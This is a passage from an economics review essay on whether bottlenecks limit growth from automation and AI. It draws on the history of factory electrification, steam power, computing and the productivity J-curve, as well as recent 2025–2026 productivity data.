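| 0.3 | 1.7% | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| 0.75 | 1.7% | −4.3% | 15.8 points | 284% |
| 0.3 | half | 1.1% | 0.1 points | not given |
| 0.5 | half | 0.7% | 1.2 points | 45% |

A loss above 100 per cent means that productivity would have fallen without new automation. The headline estimate has changed with these choices. The January draft, at σ = 0.5, attributes essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to automation. The summary of a February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), puts automation's share of past growth at around half, and the March draft puts it at 87 per cent.

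Halving the automation rate weakens the result most, since at σ = 0.3 it removes almost all of the machines' advantage. In software, machines could even have been improving more slowly than people. An error of that size is quite possible because the rate comes from a language model's interpretation of history.

A low σ, which means strong bottlenecks, makes the future gains from partial automation small, but it also reduces how much past growth automation can explain. In the table, at σ = 0.1, more than 40 per cent of past TFP growth might have occurred without any new automation. It would be inconsistent to use a low σ to predict small gains from AI and a higher one to show that automation has driven growth since 1950.

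The accounting also gives a rough estimate of σ, though Jones and Tonetti do not use it that way. At σ = 0.75, people's skills and everything else in the baseline would have had to get worse by at least 4.3 per cent a year for 73 years, which is absurd. If the baseline did not get worse, σ can be at most slightly below 0.3 with their automation rate, or about 0.65 with half that rate. This is evidence against a σ close to 1, and it is independent of the estimates for machines and workers. However, it depends on the automation rate, which is uncertain.

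### Suppliers that improve at different speeds

In *Bottlenecks* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson test for weak links between industries, where a missing complementary innovation holds back progress, as in their car example quoted earlier. An industry that needs improvements from all its suppliers should do worse when a few improve quickly and the rest don't improve than when all improve evenly, even if the average improvement is the same.

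Suppose two suppliers both improve by 5 per cent a year. After twenty years each is 2.7 times as productive, and so is an industry that depends on both. If instead one improves by 10 per cent a year and the other not at all, the first is 6.7 times as productive, but at σ = 0.5 the industry is only 1.7 times as productive.

Acemoglu and his co-authors looked at how fast productivity grew among each industry's suppliers and how much that growth varied among them. They found that productivity grew more slowly in industries whose suppliers' growth varied more, and they found a similar pattern in patents. The variation between industries increased considerably after the 1980s. They calculate that if it had stayed at its 1977–1987 level, US manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007.

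The direction of the effect is plausible, but doubling the growth rate of all manufacturing is a lot to attribute to it. Electronics improved far faster than most industries in these decades, so the measure of unevenness among an industry's suppliers partly reflects how much electronics it buys. Anything else that held back the buyers of electronics, such as foreign competition or the cost of reorganising around computers, could be mistaken for a bottleneck among suppliers. The measured productivity of electronics also depends heavily on how statisticians adjust for quality, and overestimating it would exaggerate the variation among suppliers. The result also doesn't give a value of σ that a model of AI could use.

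### A hundred and fifty years at 2 per cent

US income per person has grown at a nearly steady rate of about 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century, which amounts to an almost twentyfold rise over 150 years. Either great inventions change growth very little, or growth would have slowed without them. Charles Jones considers the second explanation possible but pessimistic, because AI might then only keep US growth at 2 per cent for a while longer.

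Both readings fit the line equally well, because they differ only about what would have happened otherwise. Other evidence tends to support the second. Bloom and colleagues' findings suggest that steady growth took more and more research, although Fort and colleagues dispute that ideas are what became scarce. The freezing exercise also supports the second reading. If it is even roughly right, automation was responsible for most TFP growth after 1950 without ever making growth accelerate, because machines took over the remaining human tasks at a fairly steady rate.

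A technology that raised output by half within twenty years would have added about 2 percentage points to annual growth for two decades and left incomes permanently above their earlier trend. The steady line shows no such rise. If the same gain had taken fifty years, about as long as Jones thinks electricity and computers needed to change the economy, it would have added only 0.8 points a year, and a gradual slowdown elsewhere could have hidden it completely.

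## The historical record of steam and electricity

American factories began using electric motors to drive machinery in about 1883, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Economists often cite this delay to show how long an economy takes to make full use of a general-purpose technology. Electrification is also a good test of the task models, because the motor transformed factories while people still did most of the tasks.

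### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, uses engineering journals of the time to reconstruct how factories electrified. In a typical factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop work in a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work moved between them in a different order.

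The first electric factories put a motor where the engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through pulleys and shafts. The electricity came from a dam upriver, so the mill could use distant water power, but little changed on the factory floor.

During the 1890s, some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. This "group drive" let a factory shut down one workshop while the others ran, and it gave architects more freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power by belt from a single engine.

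The last step was "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. A few firms tried it before 1900, but it became the usual method only after the First World War. Firms could now arrange machines in the order the work required and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. Factories no longer needed several floors to keep the machines close to the engine, or heavy walls to hold up the shafting. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how firms could build light, single-storey factories in which materials moved steadily from one end to the other.

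The table uses horsepower figures from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Steam driving machines directly (million horsepower) | Electric share of factory power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.02 | 4.6 | under 1% |
| 1899 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 5% |
| 1909 | 4.6 | 12.1 | 25% |
| 1919 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 53% |
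| 1929 | 33.8 | 8.0 | 78% |
| 1939 | 44.8 | 6.0 | 86% |

Until about 1919, factories mostly added electric motors without scrapping their steam engines. Steam capacity grew by half between 1899 and 1909 and did not fall substantially until the 1920s, when it dropped by a third.

The last column somewhat overstates how much of the work the motors did. With unit drive, each motor had to be strong enough for its own machine's heaviest load, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive.

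### Gains that did not come from cheaper power

Saving energy was a minor benefit. Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving was less than 1 per cent of those costs. Devine estimates that driving machinery probably made up about a twentieth of total costs, even with equipment and maintenance included. If that power had become free, the earlier formula would give a gain of about 5 per cent at σ = 0.5, or 11 per cent if the factory had put all the savings into its other tasks.

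Manufacturers reported much more than that. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those who spoke at engineering meetings were probably enthusiasts, so the average factory may have gained less. But the reasons they gave for these gains are believable. Workers spent less time moving materials, slipping belts no longer slowed the machines, and a breakdown stopped one machine instead of a whole department.

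In the terms of the task models, the motor made people and machines more productive at tasks it did not take over. The formula holds productivity in those tasks fixed, so it leaves out most of the benefit. If AI also lets firms reorganise the work around it, the formula will leave out a large part of AI's benefit too.

National figures show a sudden rise in US manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Between 1919 and 1929, output rose by 64 per cent while hours worked fell by 5 per cent and capital grew by only 8 per cent. David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year over the previous three decades and by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause.

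The effect on the wider economy was much smaller. Over the decade, TFP rose by about 76 per cent in manufacturing, but by 14 per cent in farming and 22 per cent across the private economy. Growth across the private economy was about 2 per cent a year, even though manufacturing, a large sector, improved at nearly three times that rate.

### Why factories waited

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation of the delay in a 1990 article comparing the dynamo with the computer, which had also done little for measured productivity by then. His main argument was that factories electrified slowly because of "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" built for steam and water power (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*).

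Suppose an old steam factory can make a product for $1.00 in wages, materials and power. A new electric factory could make it for 80 cents, plus 30 cents for the building and equipment. The owner has already paid for the old factory, so replacing it would raise the cost per unit from $1.00 to $1.10. But a firm that needs a new factory anyway will choose the electric one, since a new steam factory would cost $1.30 per unit if its building and equipment cost the same. Electrification therefore depended heavily on how fast firms were building, and they invested a great deal in the 1920s.

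Factories also lacked machine tools designed for electric motors. Existing tools still had pulleys for belts, and in 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan called for "a complete re-design of present machine tools with motor operation alone in view". That year several large lathe makers had adapted 30 per cent of their models for motors. In 1928 a textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a trend. David adds that people had to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places, and that this work gradually produced experienced architects and engineers.

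Cheap electricity also came late. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity. Power companies then built larger stations with steam turbines and connected them over wider areas. David and Wright report that the companies' prices fell substantially in real terms after 1914–1917. By 1919, factories bought the electricity for 57 per cent of their motor capacity. Small firms that could not have afforded a generator could now build factories around electric motors.

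### Steam was slower still

Steam took even longer to have much effect. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, estimates its contribution to British growth by adding up firms' extra investment in steam power and the productivity gains that came with it. Steam contributed little before 1830, and its effect peaked about a hundred years after James Watt's engine of the 1760s. Even then, it added less to annual growth than computers and communications later did. Crafts doubts that unmeasured effects would change these conclusions.

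Steam seems to have been delayed because the technology itself was not good enough until high-pressure engines arrived after 1850. Factories needed little reorganisation to use it. According to Devine, American manufacturers who switched from water power to steam kept the same shafts and belts, and chose steam mainly for its cost and its availability in every season and location.

Steam and electricity have different implications for AI, though economists often group them together as slow general-purpose technologies. If AI is like early steam, better models matter most, but if it is like the electric motor, changes in how firms work matter more.

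### Inventors and users who wait for each other

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, argue that markets tend to develop general-purpose technologies too slowly. The firm that improves the motor and the firms that design machines for it depend on each other's progress, but neither side controls the other's.

A motor maker and a toolmaker may both hold back when the return on each one's investment depends on the other's. Suppose a better motor costs $8 million to develop and earns its maker $5 million if machine tools stay as they are, or $12 million if they are redesigned. The redesign also costs the toolmaker $8 million, and earns $5 million without the better motor or $12 million with it. If both invest, each makes a profit of $4 million, but a firm that invests alone loses $3 million. If each expects the other to do nothing, neither will invest,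 and each will seem to have been right about the other.

Even if nobody waits, the maker of a better motor has too little reason to invest, because part of the benefit goes to the people who use it. The users also depend on one another, because printers who buy today's motors help pay for the better ones that weavers will buy later. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that if makers and users deal with each other only through ordinary market transactions, both will innovate "too little, too late".

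Closer relationships between suppliers and users can help users reorganise. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and install them for free, and its sales department used engineers to promote productivity gains as well as electric power. The company had a reason to pay for part of its users' reorganisation because it gained customers for its electricity.

It is hard to tell how much of the actual delay came from poor coordination. In the example of the old and new factories, rebuilding costs more than it saves, so keeping the old factory makes sense even with perfect coordination. A long delay therefore doesn't prove that the market failed.

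### Can output fall first?

Complementary innovations also take up workers and money that could have produced something else. Helpman and Trajtenberg include this in a model of growth in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*. When a new general-purpose technology appears, firms invest in the inputs it needs, but the technology does not raise output until enough of those inputs exist. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall during this first phase, and growth picks up only in the second.

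Suppose 100 workers each produce one unit a year, and 10 of them stop to design equipment for a new technology. Output falls to 90 units a year. If the equipment takes five years to design and then makes everyone 40 per cent more productive, output rises to 140 when the designers return to production. Anyone who judged the technology by output alone during those five years would have called it a failure, even though nothing had gone wrong.

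Industries adopt a general-purpose technology at different times. *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996) models industries adopting one after another, which produces a series of smaller two-phase cycles before sustained growth begins. The electric motor also spread unevenly. In 1889, printers and publishers owned more than a quarter of all motor capacity in manufacturing because they needed clean and steady power.

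The evidence that electrification lowered productivity at first is weak. Output per unit of capital in US manufacturing fell by 30 per cent between 1899 and 1919, which looks like firms investing ahead of the benefits, but it had also fallen by 30 per cent in the previous twenty years, when factories had hardly any electric motors. Total factor productivity in manufacturing kept growing slowly throughout. Jovanovic and Rousseau, in *General Purpose Technologies*, also find a weaker productivity slowdown during electrification than during the age of computers.

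### What the task models miss

Factories were slow to electrify largely because they lacked suitable buildings, machine tools and experience. Motors and the power supply also had to become cheaper, but by about 1900 engineers knew how to put a motor on almost any machine. The main obstacle was therefore not the bottleneck in the task models, which is a task that machines cannot yet do.

Electricity removed some human work, such as oiling shafts, adjusting belts and carrying heavy parts, but people still operated the machines in 1929. This counts against the claim that a technology must automate every essential step before it can transform production. It counts less against Ramani and Wang's version, in which AI must "transform" the steps, because new factory layouts changed many steps without automating them.

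It is less clear whether the gain was a one-time rise in the level of productivity or a lasting rise in its growth rate. Manufacturing TFP grew by 0.7 per cent a year between 1889 and 1909, by 5.3 per cent in the 1920s, and by about 2 per cent between 1929 and 1937. The slowdown after 1929 looks like the end of a one-time gain from reorganising factories. But growth stayed well above its 1889–1909 rate, and David and Wright think the 1920s in many respects began a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. The Great Depression makes the 1929–1937 figure hard to interpret, but growth did not keep rising after the 1920s.

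Unlike an electric motor, AI might help redesign the workplace as well as do some of the work in it. It could draw up a new layout or write software to connect old systems, which would shorten the part of the delay caused by missing knowledge. It would help less where an existing building is still usable and too expensive to replace.

### Obstacles attract effort

Historians of technology have a more optimistic view of bottlenecks. In his 1983 history of electric power networks, Thomas Hughes calls a part of a system that has fallen behind the rest a "reverse salient", a military term for a section of an advancing front line that has failed to keep up. Engineers can see which part is holding everything back, so they concentrate on it.

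In early electric power, solving one problem exposed another. Direct current was too expensive to send over long distances, so engineers turned to alternating current, but factories lacked a good motor that ran on it. Nikola Tesla invented one in 1888, and Westinghouse began selling it four years later. Many machine tools needed to run at different speeds, but the motor's speed was hard to vary, and in 1901 engineers were still looking for an efficient solution.

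Factories eventually worked around this last obstacle. As manufacturers bought more specialised machines, each machine needed a narrower range of speeds, so ordinary motors were good enough. Devine is unsure whether the cheap motors helped to cause this specialisation or merely benefited from it. Either way, a model with a fixed list of tasks would have treated variable speed as essential even as it became less important.

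The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg made a similar argument in 1969. He called such imbalances "focusing devices" because they direct inventors to a particular problem. One of his examples is high-speed steel, which let cutting tools work so fast that the rest of the machine became the weak point and makers had to strengthen it. Better steel also led to new machine tool designs after 1901, many of which had a place to mount a motor.

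These cases support Coey's objection that the weakest links attract the most effort to improve them. They also show how long improvement can take, since toolmakers had not finished their redesign 24 years after Duncan called for it. Some obstacles persist despite such effort. Inventors from Edison onwards tried to make storing electricity cheap, but it remained expensive for about a century. Histories of successful systems tend to overrepresent the problems that somebody solved.

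### How much of the 1920s was electricity?

David and Wright credit electricity with only part of the surge. European immigration had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, but war and then new laws largely stopped it. Real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, so employers had good reason to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. Moving assembly lines, which Ford had promoted openly to other manufacturers, spread at the same time. They were a separate innovation, although electric power suited them.

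Britain electrified later than the United States but did so quickly, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electricity about as widely as American ones. TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 per cent a year before 1914 to 1.9 per cent between 1924 and 1937, still far below the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that American factories gained more from electricity because employers there had more experience of high wages and could hire more high-school graduates, who were easier to train for changing routines.

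The timing of the American surge is also open to question. In *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2002) use a statistical filter to separate the trend in output per worker from the business cycle. They find that the trend sped up mainly between 1906 and 1924, and that part of the rapid growth of the 1920s was cyclical. Labour productivity in manufacturing grew by 5 per cent a year in that decade, but growth measured over whole cycles rose only from 1.3 per cent a year in 1889–1906 to 2.2 per cent in 1906–1929.

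On these figures, electricity could still have caused the improvement, but the usual account of a long delay followed by a sudden jump is exaggerated, because the trend began to rise when motors supplied less than a quarter of factory power.

Ristuccia and Solomou find a similar link between electricity and faster trend growth in Britain and Japan, but not in Germany. German productivity grew by 2.8 per cent a year between 1925 and 1938, hardly faster than in its good periods before 1914. They argue that the First World War and its aftermath set Germany back too far. That is plausible, but one exception matters when there are only four countries to compare.

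Evidence from individual factories avoids some of these problems. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, finds that in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, factories that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not. If electricity raised productivity at factories that adopted it before the 1920s, the national figures grew slowly partly because few factories had adopted it by then.

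### Is "general-purpose technology" a useful category?

David and Wright use the concept of a general-purpose technology but worry that it "may be getting out of hand". The economists Richard Lipsey, Cliff Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw tightened the definition and still ended up with a long list, including the waterwheel, railways, lasers, the internet and the factory system. Rosenberg has suggested chemical engineering as another example. David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions, and suggest that some of these technologies were parts of larger revolutions. The economic historian Alexander Field goes further and questions whether economic history needs the concept at all.

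The history of steam gives critics of general-purpose technology theory a strong case. In *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (2004), Crafts attributes the whole acceleration in British labour productivity to technological change, yet steam's effect was small and came late. Many less famous inventions must therefore account for most of the acceleration, and a theory that explains growth by a few great technologies could easily overlook them.

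Prediction is also harder than it looks because economists usually call a technology general-purpose after it has spread widely and paid off. A list of past cases will therefore contain many long delays that ended in success and few that led nowhere. David and Wright accept that the history of electricity can show when it is too early to be disappointed in a new technology, but they reject the conclusion that a surge in productivity must eventually come.

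## The historical record of computing

Computers are the closest precedent for AI because they made one kind of mental work, arithmetic, almost free. Banks, insurers and observatories once employed rooms full of people with the job title "computer" to do it. Machines now do nearly all arithmetic, but people still do most of the related mental work.

Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimates that computer performance has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the measure. Almost all of the improvement came after the 1930s. Efficiency rose perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, while computer power grew 55 per cent a year from 1940 to 2001, as Nordhaus found in *The Progress of Computing* (2001). At that rate, it doubles every 19 months.

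Computers hardly raised national productivity at first. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and economists call this the Solow paradox.

Part of the explanation is that computers made up a small share of costs. If they make up 1 per cent of costs and improve by 20 per cent a year, they add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel pointed out in 1994 that computers were only about 2 per cent of the US capital stock, so they were not "everywhere".

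### The surge of 1995–2004

US productivity growth doubled in the mid-1990s, then halved about a decade later. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) estimates how much information technology contributed to both changes. The estimate includes the extra computers, software and communications equipment that firms gave their workers, and the productivity gains of the industries that make these products.

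| Period | Growth in output per hour, a year | From firms' use of IT | From more productive IT industries | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 1.56% | 0.41 points | 0.36 points | 0.79 points |
| 1995–2004 | 3.06% | 0.78 points | 0.72 points | 1.56 points |
| 2004–2012 | 1.56% | 0.36 points | 0.28 points | 0.92 points |

On these figures, IT accounts for about half of the speed-up and slightly more than half of the slowdown. Nine years of growth 1.5 points above the earlier rate left output per hour about 14 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. Growth then returned to its earlier rate, so the surge looks like a level effect.

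The division between IT and everything else is less clear in practice than in the table. If a retailer uses computers to reorganise its warehouses, much of the gain appears in the last column. The McKinsey Global Institute found in 2001 that six industries, including retail and wholesale trade as well as computers and semiconductors, accounted for nearly all of the acceleration up to 2000. But Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025) attribute the surge mainly to the US role in the global IT sector, and note that other rich countries with slowing productivity had no such surge.

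John Fernald showed in 2014 that the slowdown began before the financial crisis of 2008. He also found that the slowdown was concentrated in the industries that produce IT or use it intensively, which suggests that the gains from the 1990s had largely run out.

Computing kept improving rapidly for about ten years after productivity growth weakened. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), which accounts for new types of chip and cloud computing, finds that the cost of computation fell rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed. In *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle* (2023), Hampton concludes that growth is more likely to be limited by how organisations work than by computing power.

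### Firms that reorganised

Studies of individual firms support this conclusion. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, followed 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers added about as much to output as their cost would suggest, but over five to seven years their contribution was up to five times as large. Computers do not get better with age, so the extra gain presumably came from changes that firms made around them.

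Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt looked for those changes in a 2002 study of large US firms. Firms that used more IT also tended to let workers make more decisions and to employ more educated people, and firms that combined all three were more productive. For example, daily sales figures are more useful to a shop if its manager knows how to read them and is allowed to change what the shop orders.

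A correlation between computer use and firm performance could simply mean that good managers buy computers and also run their firms well. *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), by Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, offers a better test. Workplaces in Britain got more out of IT when American multinationals owned them than when other multinationals did, and workplaces that Americans took over began to get more out of it afterwards. The paper links the difference to American firms' stricter practices in hiring, promoting and rewarding staff. Takeovers are not random, but comparing workplaces before and after a takeover holds the site and the country constant.

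### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation costs money, and official statistics omit much of what that money buys. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) show how this omission can lower measured productivity at first and raise it later.

Suppose a firm uses $100 million of labour and capital a year to produce $100 million of goods. One year it moves $10 million of that labour from its usual work to designing new procedures and training colleagues, so it produces only $90 million of goods. Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. But the firm has also created new procedures worth $10 million, so its true output is still $100 million.

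Now suppose the procedures bring in $1.5 million a year. The firm sells $101.5 million of goods with the same measured inputs, so its productivity appears to be 1.5 per cent higher than at the start. This is again misleading, because the procedures are an input that nobody counted. Measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. Helpman and Trajtenberg's model of general-purpose technologies has a similar dip, but here part of the dip is a measurement error.

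Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson use stock prices to estimate the hidden investment. If each extra dollar of computers a firm owns raises its market value by much more than a dollar, the excess may be the value of the skills and procedures that go with the computers. After correcting for the hidden investment related to hardware and software, they estimate that US TFP was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure at the end of 2017.

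This is a substantial correction, but if it had built up evenly over thirty years, it would have added only half a percentage point a year to growth. The correction also depends on accurate stock prices. Investors may pay more for a firm with many computers because it has little competition, or because they are too optimistic, as they were about internet companies in 1999.

### Tests of the J-curve on AI

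The most detailed test so far is *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which uses a survey of American manufacturers, conducted with the US Census Bureau, about 2017 and 2021. The AI it studies predates ChatGPT. A typical use is a camera system that learns to spot defects in finished products.

Factories that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.33 per cent lower total factor productivity. When McElheran and colleagues used a statistical method meant to isolate the effect of AI, the estimated loss rose to about 44 per cent. That figure applies to businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had AI expertise, and the researchers do not consider it typical. It seems too large to take literally even for those businesses.

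The gains came later and were smaller. Among younger plants, the same increase in AI use was associated with about 2 per cent higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8 per cent growth in employment, while employment across the sector fell by 1.5 per cent. These results cover only businesses that survived, so they make adoption look safer than it was. The data do not show when the average adopter broke even.

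Measurement error explains part of the early losses in the original J-curve, but the losses here were at least partly real. Factories held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. At older plants, about half of the TFP loss came from dropping management practices that had worked, such as closely monitoring production, which many American manufacturers had copied from Toyota. The firm that owns a factory may also lose less than the factory does. By one estimate, plants that did not use AI themselves had 40 per cent higher labour productivity if they belonged to a firm that did.

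National figures are harder to interpret. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that the AI "take-off" was finally visible (Fortune, 2026). The US government had just cut its estimate of new jobs in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while output kept growing, and Brynjolfsson put productivity growth for the year at about 2.7 per cent. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (The Nightly) estimated 1.9 per cent, just below the long-run average. The official figure for the year to the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

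In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026) do not yet find strong evidence of a lasting rise in productivity growth. Labour productivity has grown well over the past three years, but the San Francisco Fed's measure of TFP has grown only modestly. They note that the signals were similarly mixed at the start of the 1990s surge, which economists recognised only once it was well under way. The Kansas City Fed (2026) finds that the improvement since 2022 is larger than the one before the pandemic but comes from fewer industries. This narrower base is not necessarily a bad sign, since the surge of the late 1990s was also concentrated.

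The J-curve is difficult to test with such figures because it predicts a dip and then a recovery, so both weak and strong growth can fit it. Evidence from factories is more useful because it can show whether the same firms lose first and gain later.

### Computers' share of income

In the bottleneck models, if σ is below 1 and computers keep doing the same tasks, their share of income should fall as they get cheaper, because firms do not buy enough extra computing power to make up for the lower price. This prediction does not depend on a delay.

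Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Jones's 2025 talk *AI and Economic Growth* gives lower figures but the same pattern, with a rise from 2.5 to 3.1 per cent and then a fall to about 2. Farm machinery is similar. Companies like John Deere make remarkable machines but are still a tiny part of the economy, as AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out.

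Jones and Tonetti present the fall as support for an elasticity well below 1. The direction of the change is consistent with that, but its size is a problem for their interpretation. The table shows what the standard formula predicts if computers start at 4.3 per cent of income, keep doing the same tasks and become cheaper relative to everything else.

| σ | Computers' share after a tenfold fall in price | After a hundredfold fall |
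|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 4.3% |

The actual share is 3.0 per cent. If the price fell tenfold, much less than the cost of a single calculation did, this share implies a σ of about 0.84. Bottlenecks would then be far weaker than with Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3. Making a third of the economy infinitely productive, as in their example of cognitive work, would raise output more than eightfold instead of by 19 per cent.

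Computers have taken on new tasks, which could reconcile their share with a σ of 0.3. Since 2000 they have taken over much of the work of travel agents, map makers and film processors. By the same formula, a tenfold fall in price would leave their share at 3.0 per cent if the number of tasks they did, relative to all others, rose about three and a half times. New tasks would also explain why the share rose in the late 1990s, when computer prices were falling very quickly. If the tasks had been fixed and σ was below 1, the share should have fallen then too.

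The fall could also have causes unrelated to σ. The peak came during a bubble, when many firms bought equipment they turned out not to need. Firms have also moved work from their own machines to shared data centres, which keep each machine busier. Spending may have shifted from hardware to software, which a measure of hardware leaves out. Finally, statisticians cannot observe what a firm's own computers earn, so they calculate it from the value of the machines and the cost of owning them. That cost includes the machines' loss of value, so if computer prices fall more slowly, each dollar of equipment costs less to own and the calculated income falls.

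So the record is evidence against a σ above 1, because the share should then have risen strongly as prices fell. Distinguishing a σ of 0.3 from one of 0.8 would require a count of the tasks that computers took on, which nobody has made.

### Research with free calculation

Computing also automated part of the work of discovery. In the essay that Conversable Economist quotes, Jones notes that many earlier technologies did the same by providing better scientific tools, without changing the 2 per cent trend.

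His example of inverting a matrix, a table of numbers, comes from his own field. Economists invert matrices to estimate how several factors at once, such as schooling and investment, are related to growth. The work grows with roughly the cube of the number of variables, so twenty variables take about eight times as much calculation as ten. Before computers, economists had to limit themselves to a few carefully chosen variables. Computers removed that limit, but economists still have to judge which variables matter and what the results mean.

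Fast calculation can partly replace judgement about which explanations to test. In *I Just Ran Two Million Regressions* (1997), the economist Xavier Sala-i-Martin had a computer try huge numbers of combinations of about sixty variables that might explain why some countries grow faster than others, so nobody had to choose a combination in advance. But the data became the bottleneck, because running more regressions did not add more countries, and a correlation that appears in most regressions still may not be a cause.

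Particle physics has used computers more heavily than almost any other science and, according to the British research project AI4HEP, has applied machine learning for around four decades. Yet people still do much of the important work, as Bronwyn Hall (2025) pointed out in the discussion of Benjamin Jones's paper.

In particle physics, computing sped up an old task and also made possible experiments that nobody could have run before. In the 1950s and 1960s, laboratories photographed the tracks that particles left in tanks of liquid and employed people to look through the pictures for unusual ones. Electronic detectors and computers later took over this work. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva can produce about a billion collisions a second, which is too many for any number of people to look through.

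Computing also gave physicists new work. They write simulations, decide which collisions the computers should keep, and maintain millions of lines of software. According to a post on the particle-physics blog Borborigmi (2026), "resolving compilation errors, library dependencies, or algorithmic inefficiencies" takes up much of researchers' time. These tasks did not exist when physicists studied collisions in photographs, so a model with a fixed list of tasks would have left them out.

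Hall's case weakens the assumption that automating many research tasks leaves few for people. It does not show how much computing accelerated physics, because nobody knows what the field would have found without it. People may not keep the new tasks. According to the same blog post, AI will probably take over much of the programming, and research will advance far more rapidly as a result.

### A wider range of tasks

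Computers went from calculating payrolls to booking flights and editing photographs, so the common claim that they did one kind of task while AI keeps taking on new kinds somewhat overstates the difference. But computers took on each new task only after someone had written a program for it. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in 2003 that computers replaced people mainly in tasks that follow explicit rules. People kept the work where nobody could state the rules, as in writing a persuasive letter or recognising a face.

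AI models learn from examples and take instructions in ordinary language, so the same model can move from one task to another without a new program for each. Jones reports that in late 2024 he gave OpenAI's reasoning model o1 Pro an economic growth problem that had taken him a couple of hours at the whiteboard. It returned five pages of equations with the right answer in five minutes. He admits he was lucky the first time, since the model also makes mistakes. But it worked out the whole derivation, whereas a conventional program would have done only the calculations he specified. He still had to choose the problem and check the answer, though o1 Pro is now two years old.

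The range of tasks a machine can do matters more than how good it becomes at any one of them. Computers account for 3 per cent of income, so making them infinitely productive would raise output by only about 1.3 per cent at σ = 0.3 and 3 per cent at σ = 0.5. The corresponding gains for all cognitive work are 19 and 50 per cent. Jones and Tonetti's exercise of freezing automation in 1950 supports this, since most of the later growth depended on machines taking on more tasks.

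The market for computers shows early signs of new uses. In the third quarter of 2026, US investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026). Prices, which had been falling, rose at a rate of 13.1 per cent (Baker, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, 2026). If computers had only become cheaper to make, firms would have bought more of them at lower prices. Since prices rose, demand must have risen too, in this case because firms expect AI to do new work. Computers' share of income may therefore be rising again, as it did in the late 1990s, though firms could be wrong about future demand, as many were then.

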